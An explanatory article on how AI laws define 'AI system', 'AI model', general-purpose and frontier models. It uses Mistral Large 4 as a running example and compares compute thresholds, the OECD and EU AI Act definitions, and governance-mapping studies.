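# "AI system" or "frontier model": how the words in AI laws decide what they can govern

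## What is the difference between an AI system, an AI model and a frontier model?

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and voluntary commitments that bind or guide the people who build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of these texts attach duties to "AI systems", a term broad enough to cover a spam filter, a credit-scoring program and a chatbot. A newer group applies more narrowly, to the large trained models inside products such as ChatGPT, or only to the most powerful of those models. When lawmakers choose between these terms, they also decide, sometimes without meaning to, which company has to comply and when.

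The terms "AI system" and "AI model" are hard to keep apart. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched regulations, standards and academic papers and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms (with some double counting) and 43 of "AI model". Many of the model definitions rely on the word "system". Most of the legal and standards definitions go back to the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Sun and colleagues propose a clearer distinction for today's neural networks. Under their proposal, a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that use those parameters. A system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs.

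### From training run to hiring tool

Mistral Large 4, which the Paris company Mistral released in October 2026, is a useful example. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. The training run took roughly two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). During this kind of training, the model is unfinished and there is no product yet. Software feeds the model text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

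The run produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Large 4 has about a trillion of them. Engineers use "weights" and "parameters" almost interchangeably. The weights and the architecture together make up the AI model. The model can't do anything until somebody loads it onto a computer and gives it a way to receive a question and return an answer.

On 6 October, Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API. An API, or application programming interface, lets other companies' software send requests to the model on Mistral's machines and get answers back. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, Mistral planned to monitor this access and automatically block malicious requests. So customers were reaching a model with an interface, a monitor and a filter around it. That is an AI system under Sun and colleagues' definition, though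 developers and customers still call it "the model".

Suppose a software firm builds a hiring tool on the API. The tool collects applicants' CVs, sends each one to the model with an instruction to score it against the job description, sorts the scores and shows a recruiter the top twenty. The hiring tool is a separate AI system from Mistral's API service, although each uses the same model to make inferences. Mistral is the developer of the model. The software firm is the developer of the hiring system, or its "provider" in the European Union's terms. The employer who uses the tool is the deployer. If the firm also trains the model further on its clients' past hiring decisions (fine-tuning), it becomes a downstream modifier, and it is debatable whether it now has a new model or the old model in a new system.

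If the tool then ranks women below equally qualified men, the cause could be in the weights, in the firm's instruction or in the way the tool sorts its scores. Sun and colleagues describe several similar disputes that courts and regulators have already faced. In China, a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them at fault rather than the developer of the underlying model because it found that components of the app had led the model to produce the material. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the service at the time. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Both the ban and the remedy applied to the service, and the personal data may well have stayed in the model.

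Companies can also use the distinction between models and systems as a defence. Clearview AI, an American firm that built a facial recognition system on up to three billion images, argued that its algorithm was a neutral model, technically separate from its database. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to privacy law, so the case is weak evidence that the argument succeeded anywhere.

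### Foundation, general-purpose, frontier and open-weight models

Until about 2020, developers mostly trained a model for one job, such as sorting images or predicting loan defaults. The term "foundation model" dates from 2021 and describes a newer kind of model that a developer trains on broad data and other people adapt to many tasks. The EU AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for roughly the same thing. The term covers a model "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how the model reaches the market.

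One term is defined by how the developer trained the model and how far others can adapt it, the other by what the model can do well. A small experimental model trained on a broad range of data but poor at every task could meet the first definition and fail the second. For commercial products the difference rarely matters. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) group both terms under one label, along with frontier models and generative models (those that produce text, images or other content). They were stricter about separating models from systems, and changed most instances of "general purpose AI systems" in their earlier version because their guidance was chiefly about upstream models and less about the products that others build on them.

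"Frontier model" is a relative term. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, defines frontier models as the most advanced and capable at a given time. In May 2026 Sexton counted seven, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3. By October Mistral was comparing Large 4 with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, neither of which was on Sexton's list.

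There is no right answer to whether Large 4 is a frontier model until somebody chooses how to measure it. Journal du Net calls it one. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Franzen, more cautiously, that it is "at the frontier of open weight models". *Mistral Large 4*, from news.at, points out that Mistral's own model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights, places Chinese open models ahead of it on one general index. Legislators have usually measured this by counting the calculations that went into training, and in American state law a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

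"Open-weight" describes only access to a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported on 29 October that Mistral had put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Large 4 had been a closed model, but now anyone with the hardware could run and alter it (the examples in the model card use eight graphics processors). An open-weight model is not necessarily open source in the usual sense. According to news.at, Mistral permits further training and commercial use of Large 4 but asks for a separate licence from anyone who wants to offer it as a service to others. Publication is also hard to reverse. Pierre Stock of Mistral told Journal du Net, as a selling point, that a model is much harder to cut off once copies of its weights are all over the internet.

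A model can have several of these labels at once because each describes a different fact about it. Large 4 is a foundation model and, on any ordinary reading, a general-purpose one. It has been open-weight since 29 October. Whether it counts as a frontier model depends on who draws up the list. None of these labels applies to the hiring tool, because it is not a model.

### How to count training compute

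Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of operations rather than a speed. Sexton compares compute to roughly the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

Developers do not publish complete figures on a uniform basis, as Franzen notes, so outsiders estimate them with a rule of thumb:

C = 6 × N × D

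C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction about a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

For Mistral Large 4 it matters which N goes into the formula. The model is a "mixture of experts": its architecture contains 128 specialised sub-networks, of which only four, plus one shared expert, work at each step. Out of a trillion parameters, then, only 49 billion are active for any given token, by the figure in Mistral's announcement, and the active ones are what the rule needs. Six times 49 billion gives 294 billion operations per token. Dividing the two amounts that matter most in current law by that number gives:

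- 10^25 FLOP (the EU's line) at about 34 trillion tokens
- 10^26 FLOP (the line in California and New York) at about 340 trillion tokens

Someone who mistakenly used the full trillion parameters would calculate that the model reaches 10^25 at under 2 trillion tokens, which is too low by a factor of twenty. Later documentation from Mistral (2026) gives 52 billion active parameters, which changes the two results only slightly, to about 32 trillion and 320 trillion tokens.

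Mistral's announcement contains no token count, so the formula cannot show whether Large 4 is above or below a compute threshold. For a comparable model, V4-Pro, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports 49 billion active parameters and "more than" 32 trillion training tokens. The formula then gives at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under 10^25, and about two trillion more tokens would take the model over that threshold. Outsiders cannot know whether "more than 32" means 32.5 or 35. The same figures put V4-Pro at around a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, although Sexton lists DeepSeek V4 among the frontier models.

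A second way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by the running time and by the speed each chip sustains. If Mistral's 3,800 chips ran for sixty days, each would have to sustain about 500 trillion operations per second to reach a total of 10^25 FLOP. An inspector with access to the company's logs could check one method against the other.

A larger gap in the rule is that it normally counts only the first and longest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict tokens. Developers then train the model in other ways, using compute that isn't reflected in D. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This later training can change the model a good deal. Between the preview and the release of the weights, Mistral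 gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. The first figure is Mistral's own measurement, so part of the gain may come from a difference in testing. Still, an estimate based on pre-training tokens would be the same for both versions.

### What a legal definition does

A dictionary definition explains how people use a word, while a definition in a statute, together with the rule that uses it, determines what the law regulates, who bears the duty and what event triggers it.

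A hypothetical rule might require anyone who puts an AI system for hiring on the market to test it for bias first. The object is the hiring tool, the duty-bearer is the software firm, and the trigger is the sale. Mistral has no duty under this rule, even if the bias comes from its model's weights. If the rule covered a "general-purpose AI model" instead, Mistral would have to test before release, possibly before anyone had thought of building a hiring tool, and the software firm would have no duty. If the rule applied to whoever uses the hiring tool, the employer would have to do the testing, despite probably knowing the least about how the model works, though also the most about the job.

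A law needs to define what triggers a duty as carefully as it defines what the duty covers. If "release" triggers the duty to test, the duty for Large 4 could have started on 6 October, when the API preview came out, or on 29 October, when the weights did, after three more weeks of training. Tests on the preview would not have been tests of the model that people downloaded. If the duty starts when training passes a certain amount of compute, it starts even earlier, perhaps in the middle of a run, at a moment that only the developer can observe.

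Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases that its purpose does not require, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that its purpose does require. Broad wording does little harm when the duty is light, such as telling customers they are talking to a machine, but a lot of harm when the duty is expensive.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, shows how a definition can be over-inclusive. It defined an AI system as "any data system, software, hardware, application, tools, or utility" that runs even partly on AI, which Sun and colleagues quote as an example of all-encompassing wording. If a legislature used that definition in a law against catastrophic misuse and required months of safety testing for everything it covered, an email program with a spam filter would have to be tested.

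Sexton gives a current example of under-inclusion. OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw are agentic systems, meaning software that connects a model to a computer's functions so it can carry out tasks by itself. They are not frontier models, and Sexton concludes that rules for models will not cover them. That is slightly too strong, because such a rule can still apply to the model inside if that model is powerful enough. But the rule would not cover the connecting software or the risks of giving a model control of a computer. Developers also connect these platforms to models well below the frontier, so some agentic systems would not be covered at all.

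## Which of these terms do governance documents use?

Most governance documents use the general terms. In the largest collection of AI laws and policies that researchers have sorted by wording, "AI system" and "AI model" are common, while frontier models get little emphasis. However, the collection is mostly American and includes bills that never passed alongside laws in force. Smaller studies of legal definitions support this finding, and one also suggests that, outside the United States and China, the newer terms are defined mainly in non-binding documents.

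### The AGORA archive and the MIT mapping

The AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is a public collection of laws, regulations, standards and policies about AI. It opened in July 2024 with several hundred documents and now has more than a thousand. Readers can search the full texts and filter them by jurisdiction, date and whether a legislature has enacted them.

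AGORA includes only documents that deal directly and substantively with the development, deployment or use of AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory, the part of CSET that runs the archive, deliberately leaves out general laws such as securities regulation, civil rights law and the common law of tort (the rules on suing for harm), even though a court could apply any of them to a chatbot.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that catalogues AI risks, uses the archive for its AI Governance Mapping. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, piloted the method on more than 950 documents, and an update in April 2026 extended it to over 1,000. A large language model does the reading. For each document it records which of 24 risks and 14 economic sectors the text covers, and how fully. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal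 AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, give the scale for risks:

- 1 (none): the document does not mention the risk.
- 2 (minimal): the document mentions the risk in a few sentences at most, with no specific measures against it.
- 3 (good): the document sets out measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

A document scores for a risk only if it discusses the risk itself. For example, a bill that sets up an oversight board scores nothing for "governance failure" unless it also describes how such a board might fail.

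The model's task here was simpler. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, it checked each document for mentions of ten technical terms, including "AI systems", "AI models", "generative AI" and "compute threshold". A search found no published figures for the number of documents that mention each term. Those numbers are in an interactive chart, and the written findings only rank the terms. "AI systems" and "AI models" have broad coverage, while "task-specific AI", "predictive AI" and "generative AI" have less, though still substantial, coverage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative concludes that current documents generally don't target specific kinds of system.

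It then infers a possible gap in the rules for open-source AI from a lack of emphasis on "frontier and closed systems". This is harder to follow, because open-source AI is close to the opposite of a closed system. A newsletter's summary of the April 2026 report, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* by learnbydoingwithsteven, makes more sense. It lists frontier AI, foundation models and open-weight systems together as the terms that get limited attention. However, the summary is second-hand and doesn't give figures for the terms either.

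Before using a language model to classify a thousand legal texts, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best, so it classified the rest. Those six documents are well under 1% of the archive, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way, with spot-checks in the meantime. It also warns that the model tends to find coverage that isn't there when a text is full of governance language.

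This weakness probably matters less for terms than for risks, because a text search can show whether a bill contains the words "frontier model". For the count to be meaningful, though, someone still has to decide whether a bill that refers to "10^26 operations" but never uses the word "threshold" counts as mentioning a compute threshold.

### Borrowed definitions

One reason why "AI system" is so common is that drafters copy. Aspen Digital, the technology policy programme of the Aspen Institute, has published a handbook of legal definitions of AI for legislators and their staff. It doesn't try to collect every definition. Its contributors, mostly lawyers and technology policy specialists, chose the influential ones, compared each with the text it came from and analysed what the changes did. They sort the definitions into four families, each named after its ancestor:

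- "artificial intelligence", from an American defence authorisation act of 2018
- "artificial intelligence system", from the OECD
- "automated decision system", from the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2019
- "general-purpose artificial intelligence", from the EU AI Act

According to the handbook, existing and proposed laws that define AI almost always use a version of one of these. In interviews and background conversations with legislative staff, Aspen Digital found that drafters often copy whole definitions, even into laws with different aims, without knowing much about the assumptions behind them. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 and several other state bills use the OECD's updated wording.

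More surprisingly, the handbook also traces the AI definition in California's S.B. 1047 to the OECD. That bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was about very large models. It combined a general definition of AI with narrower duties. This can happen because, according to the handbook, companion terms such as "developer", "deployer" and "high-risk system" often do more than the definition of AI to determine who has to comply.

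Sun and colleagues found about half as many definitions of "AI model" as of "AI system" in official documents from the EU, the United States and China up to October 2025 and in 37 academic studies selected from 896 records. Some of these texts define only a subtype, such as the general-purpose AI model, without defining "AI model" itself. Others disagree about what a model is. In one group of definitions, it is the product of training, made of weights and an architecture. In another, it is a representation of something outside itself, such as the data or the laws of the physical world. A weather simulation easily fits the second description. Mistral Large 4 fits the first, but it is hard to say what it would represent. Two laws that apply to "AI models" may therefore cover different objects.

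### Do the frontier texts agree with each other?

Governance documents differ more in what they call the models than in how they measure them. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) compares the terms and any numerical limits in seven influential papers and policy texts. The terms were "foundation", "frontier", "dual-use" and "general purpose", in various combinations. Four texts describe training on a large amount of data, but none specifies how much. Two use the number of parameters, with a threshold of more than 10 billion in President Biden's 2023 executive order and more than 1 billion in the EU AI Act.

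As Gupta and colleagues argue, this proves that the vocabulary is unstable, but their table also shows some agreement on numbers. Five of the seven texts use 10^26 operations, though S.B. 1047 also has a lower figure for modified models. The paper that introduced "foundation model" gives no number. The EU AI Act uses 10^25, but this figure isn't directly comparable to the others. It creates a presumption that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, rather than determining whether a model is general-purpose.

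*Toward a Federal Framework*, a more recent comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reaches a similar result for duties. It covers nine frontier-specific texts up to June 2026. Six are American state bills, some of which are now law. The others are the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by the AI company Anthropic. All nine include duties for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce risks, but they differ in which models and companies they cover. California's S.B. 53, for example, combines a count of operations with the developer's revenue, while a Michigan bill uses the dollar cost of the compute.

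CSIS describes this as convergence on how to govern and divergence on what to govern. The convergence is less impressive than it looks, because CSIS chose the nine for being about frontier models, and many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups helped to shape them. Because they were chosen this way, the nine also can't show how common frontier wording is among AI laws in general.

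The best evidence from outside the United States and China is in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Five researchers read laws, guidance and strategies from the EU and nineteen countries and territories, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They counted a definition only if the text described general-purpose AI, or a recognised subtype such as generative AI, as the thing it governed. They did not count uses of the term without a definition, or mentions of "foundation models" as an example within a wider definition of AI.

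Only 22% of the recorded provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and the definitions were concentrated in guidance and strategy documents. The study is still a working paper, and one researcher was responsible for each jurisdiction, with an outside expert checking the result. Its sample favours the newer vocabulary because every instrument in it either defined general-purpose AI or addressed a risk particular to such models. The share of binding texts without a definition would therefore be even higher among all AI laws.

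### Ten texts compared

The ten texts below come from different countries and international bodies. "Yes" under open weights means the text has wording specifically for models whose weights are public. "Yes" under compute threshold means a duty or presumption depends on the amount of training compute.

| Text | Date | Binding force | Main term | Open weights | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
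| UNESCO, Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 2021 | Non-binding | AI system | No | No |
| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (as introduced) | 2022 | None; the bill lapsed in 2025 | AI system | No | No |
| China, Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | 2023 | Binding | Generative AI service | No | No |
| G7, Hiroshima Process code of conduct | 2023 | Voluntary | "Most advanced AI systems" | No | No |
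| United States, Executive Order 14110 | 2023 | Bound federal agencies; rescinded in 2025 | AI system; dual-use foundation model | Yes | Yes (10^26) |
| European Union, AI Act | 2024 | Binding | AI system; general-purpose AI model | Yes | Yes (10^25) |
| Council of Europe, Framework Convention on AI | 2024 | Binding on states that ratify it | AI system | No | No |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 2025 | Binding | AI system | No | Yes (10^26, by decree) |
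| Japan, AI Promotion Act | 2025 | Law without penalties | AI-related technology | No | No |
| California, S.B. 53 | 2025 | Binding | Frontier model | No | Yes (10^26) |

The ten texts show that governance documents mix these vocabularies, but they were picked by hand and are too few to show what percentage of documents use each term. South Korea applies a compute threshold to "AI systems" and has no separate legal category for models. California has a frontier category but no special wording for open weights, so an open-weight frontier model falls under the same rules as a closed one. Only two of the ten texts have special wording for open weights, and of those only the EU's is still in force.

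### What a count of terms cannot show

Suppose MIT published its figures and they showed that 600 documents mention "AI systems" and 60 mention "frontier AI" (both numbers are invented). Those figures would not show that legislators regulate ordinary AI ten times as heavily as frontier AI.

A document can mention a term without attaching a duty to it. A national strategy that praises open-weight models and a statute that exempts them from paperwork would each add one to the count of documents that mention them. Results for the risk categories suggest that passing mentions are common. Hung and colleagues looked at 684 American federal documents and found that, for nearly every risk, most of the documents that mention it score below 3 and give it no more than a few sentences.

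Drafts also count as much as laws, so Canada's lapsed bill would count as much as the EU AI Act. Because the 684 documents include both enacted and proposed texts, Hung and colleagues say their results measure attention in documents and don't claim to measure regulation. According to the newsletter summary of MIT's April update, 44% of the documents classed as binding in form were in force, 43% were defunct and 12% were still proposals. Users of MIT's map can filter for enacted documents, which removes this problem but not the effect of copying. If ten legislatures copy the OECD's definition, a count records ten uses of "AI system", though perhaps only the first legislature thought about what the words should cover.

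A law may cover frontier models without mentioning them if its definition of "AI system" is broad enough. The general laws that AGORA leaves out may cover them too. Schwab and colleagues allowed for this by including texts written in general AI terms that dealt with loss of control over AI or with help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because they regard both dangers as specific to advanced general-purpose AI.

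The G7's 2023 code of conduct applies only to the most advanced systems, but its main term is "AI systems", so a simple word count would group it with UNESCO's recommendation. According to Schwab and colleagues, the Hiroshima Process, which produced the code, was the first multilateral initiative to define its scope by capability.

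## Does the standard definition of an AI system cover a foundation model?

The standard definition easily covers a chatbot that runs on a foundation model, but lawyers can argue either way about the model alone. The European Union does not treat a model alone as a system, though it says so only in an explanatory paragraph of the AI Act. The answer has limited practical effect, because most duties for AI systems depend on what somebody uses the system for, and a developer can finish a foundation model long before anyone has chosen a use.

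### The OECD definition, phrase by phrase

The OECD first defined "AI system" in 2019 and changed the wording on 8 November 2023. According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the change was meant to reflect technical developments, "including with respect to generative AI". An explanatory memorandum from the OECD (2024) followed in March 2024. The main sentence of the OECD's revised definition has five parts, and a foundation model fits some of them better than others:

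- "Machine-based system": a model running on a computer clearly passes. A file of weights on a disk is less clear, because nothing is running.
- "For explicit or implicit objectives": the 2019 wording referred to a given set of objectives. The addition of "implicit" helps with language models. Engineers set targets for training, but nobody writes down what the model should aim for when a user asks it for a poem.
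- "Infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs": a language model calculates which token should come next from the text so far, so it passes once somebody runs it.
- "Predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions": "content" is new. The 2019 list had only the other three, which left some doubt about software that writes essays or draws pictures.
- "Can influence physical or virtual environments": a bare model has the most trouble here. Its output changes nothing until a person or another piece of software does something with it.

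According to the definition's second sentence, AI systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. The OECD's example of adaptation is voice recognition that adjusts to its user. A foundation model whose weights stay fixed after release does not adapt in this way, but it can still qualify, because the second sentence describes AI systems and does not add a condition.

Sun and colleagues found five different descriptions of an AI model in the memorandum, including a component of a system, a representation of something else and a function that turns inputs into outputs. In 2019 the OECD treated a model as a representation of the system's surroundings, which the system consulted before acting. By 2024 the term also covered the part that chooses the action, which makes a model much harder to tell apart from a system. The OECD itself acknowledges that people interpret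 the word "model" differently.

This does little harm in non-binding principles, and the OECD states in the memorandum that its definition "intentionally does not address the issue of liability and responsibility". But European lawmakers then used nearly the same words in texts that do allocate responsibility.

### The same words in two European texts

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act contains all five phrases. It also moves autonomy and adaptiveness into the definition, which describes an AI system as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The OECD had dropped similar wording because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changed over time.

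The change makes little difference to foundation models. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), adaptiveness is optional because the Act says only that a system "may" have it. Some autonomy is required, but not much. Software has enough if it takes a typed input and produces an output that no human controls or exactly specifies.

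The Commission published these guidelines as a draft in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They deal mainly with the difference between AI and ordinary software. Twelve paragraphs explain why the definition excludes systems such as a standard spreadsheet, a chess program that evaluates positions by fixed rules, and a forecast that repeats last week's average temperature. The Commission mentions the boundary between AI systems and general-purpose models in one sentence, which places it outside the scope of the guidelines.

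Article 2 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is closer to the OECD's wording. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention's explanatory report confirms that the drafters took the definition from the OECD's 2023 revision. As quoted in the commentary *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty says that outputs "may" influence an environment, while the OECD definition says "can".

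The Convention's obligations concern "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, and its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) includes model building and the fine-tuning of existing models as examples. So a state could treat the training of a foundation model as covered without first deciding that the weights are a system. This is probably the neatest answer to the problem in any of the general texts, although the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

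The Convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, as Wahl notes in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) had announced on 15 May. Even before the Convention takes effect, signatories must avoid steps that would defeat its purpose, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains.

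Even in force, the Convention would bind states, not developers. Each state declares how it will apply the treaty to private companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them directly, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on the AI Act. For a company like Mistral, the Convention would therefore apply through the AI Act and its definition in Article 3(1).

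### Five objects

Mistral Large 4 can exist in at least five forms, all of which can contain the same weights. The table gives two answers to whether each form is an AI system. Under the first, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds other components. Under the second, the ability to infer outputs is enough.

| Object | System if a model needs other components? | System if inference is enough? |
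|---|---|---|
| Weights stored on the developer's server | No | Arguable |
| The same weights offered for download | No | Arguable |
| The model behind an API | Disputed | Yes |
| A chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| An agent with tools | Yes | Yes |

The argument that a model needs other components to count as an AI system rests mainly on recital 97 of the AI Act. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, and they help courts interpret the articles but create no duties themselves. Recital 97 describes AI models as essential components that "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, "such as for example a user interface", to become systems (text reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

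Sun and colleagues reach the same conclusion from how the technology works. A model by itself cannot take in anything from the outside world or act on it. For instance, a model that plays a video game produces a probability for each possible move, and other software makes the move.

They also propose a test for which parts of a product belong to the model. A part belongs if the system needs it to make inferences, training changes it, and it usually stays fixed after deployment. Weights meet all three conditions. A user's question does not, and neither do the standing instructions that a company stores in its chatbot (the "system prompt") or a database that the chatbot searches for answers. The stored instructions and the database are parts of the system, and they can change a product's behaviour a great deal while the model stays the same.

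The opposing argument is that a model already does the inferring that defines an AI system. The Commission calls the ability to infer a "key, indispensable condition" for an AI system, and the OECD's memorandum describes a model as something "used to make inferences from inputs to produce outputs", which is very close to the definition of a system. Sun and colleagues concede that the OECD leaves it unclear whether the model or the system does the inferring, but they conclude that the model does, and that a system can infer only because it contains one. If so, the feature that separates AI from other software is already in the weights. A programmer can add a basic interface with a few lines of code, and it seems odd for a legal category to depend on them.

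Three details in the official texts help this argument:

- The Commission reads the definition as covering a system's whole life, in a building phase and a use phase, and not every element has to be present in both. A model without an interface might therefore be a system that is still in its building phase.
- The same guidelines give "language models that learn to predict the next token" as an example of AI systems.
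- In the OECD's 2019 framework, people could serve as the parts of a system that take in information and carry out actions. An engineer who types a question into a raw model and acts on the answer might complete the system.

None of these arguments is very strong. The example of language models looks like loose drafting, since the Commission refers elsewhere in the guidelines to AI systems that "use" such models. If the building phase were read so widely, every abandoned training run would count as an AI system, and recital 97 would be almost redundant. The AI Act also has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which would be strange if all of them were already AI systems.

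So in the EU the component argument is stronger, at least for weights that nobody is running. It is weaker in places that have copied the OECD's definition without anything like recital 97, and courts there would have more freedom to interpret the definition. Even in the EU the argument has a gap because, as JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* points out, the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model but not an AI model.

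Publishing the weights does not change this answer, since the file on Hugging Face is the same as the file on Mistral's server. It does affect the model's legal position, because Recital 97 lists direct download as one of the ways to place a general-purpose model on the market, along with software libraries, APIs and physical copies. Someone who downloads Large 4 and connects it to an interface has made an AI system, possibly without realizing it.

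The API is the most difficult of the five. Recital 97 lists APIs as a way to put *models* on the market, so a customer who pays for API access is arguably getting a model. By Sun and colleagues' test, though, anything with an interface for inputs and outputs is a system, and Mistral's preview also had monitoring and a filter. Both views can be accepted, since Mistral runs a system and through it supplies a model for customers to build on. This causes difficulty in practice when a law gives different duties to model providers and system providers, because Mistral then seems to be both.

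A chatbot raises no such problem because it has a user interface and its answers reach people who may act on them. Under the European Commission's *Recital 100*, a system that contains a general-purpose model can be a general-purpose AI system.

An agent fits the definition even better, because it can directly influence a virtual environment by running commands, editing files or sending emails. The European Commission's help desk for the AI Act thinks an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. The help desk says "typically" because agents have no legal definition, but it regards the Act's definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose model" as sufficient. Both sets of rules can apply to the same agent. Rules for AI systems cover the software that connects a model to a computer, which rules for models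 alone can miss, as Sexton warned.

### Covered by the definition, but by which duty?

Even if a court decided that the weights of Large 4 were an AI system, very little would follow. According to the European Commission, the "vast majority" of AI systems face no requirements under the AI Act. The rules for systems apply to a short list of banned practices, to high-risk systems, and to a few kinds of system that must meet transparency requirements. A stored model does not obviously belong in any of these groups.

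Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use that the provider intends for it. The Commission distinguishes this purpose, which includes the setting in which people will use the system, from the system's objectives, which are internal to it. In the Commission's example, the objective of a company's virtual assistant might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks.

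A foundation model has objectives, such as predicting the next token. But it has either no intended purpose of the kind the high-risk rules require, or hundreds of them. Mistral, for example, could truthfully say that it intends Large 4 for coding, translation, customer service and any other use its customers find.

If the duty to test a hiring tool for bias fell on Mistral, it could test Large 4 before release. But it would have to guess the job, the country and the instructions to the model, which the firm selling the tool would know. It would have to do the same for loans, school admissions and every other sensitive use. A legislature could order this, but the results might be a poor guide to any real product. Sector rules have the same limitation, as did Colorado's AI Act of 2024 as first passed, because its coverage depended on a system's role in consequential decisions such as hiring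 and lending.

For many harms, the law can reasonably wait until someone chooses a use for the model. Someone has to choose to use it for hiring before it can contribute to an unfair hiring decision, and the law can put the duty on them. Waiting works badly when the harm comes from a use that no provider intends. Nobody sells a chatbot for designing biological weapons, so no purpose-based rule requires anyone to check whether it could help design one. If that ability comes from the model's weights, every chatbot built on them may have it, and the model's developer is best placed to test for it. This kind of risk is one reason the EU has separate duties for general-purpose models.

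Models that never leave the developer fall into another gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 100* page shows. The Convention has a similar exemption, but only if the developer has not made the system available for use and testing could not interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

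The exemption in the Convention is limited. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, if research leads to systems that people can use, those systems should in principle comply with the treaty, "including in regard to their design and development". This can bring a system's earlier training back within the rules, but only if the system is released.

A developer might keep its most capable model for its own engineers, who use it to write software and design the next model. It is unclear whether the developer has made the model "available for use" if only its staff can access it, and much of what they do with it is research. If the personnel department also used the model to rank job applicants, that would be an ordinary high-risk use, with a purpose and identifiable people at risk. A regulator might then find it easier to apply the rules to the recruitment than to the research,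 even if the research were much more dangerous.

### NIST's generative AI profile

Bodies that write voluntary guidance can fix this kind of problem faster than legislatures can. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 to help organisations find and reduce the risks of AI. Sun and colleagues note that NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2019 text and an international standard.

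The framework groups its recommendations under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means working out the context of a system, including its intended purpose and who will use it, so that an organisation can decide what to measure. A hospital buying software to read X-rays can map its context fairly easily. The developer of a foundation model gets stuck at this step because the model has no single intended purpose, and it would have the same problem under the high-risk rules of the AI Act.

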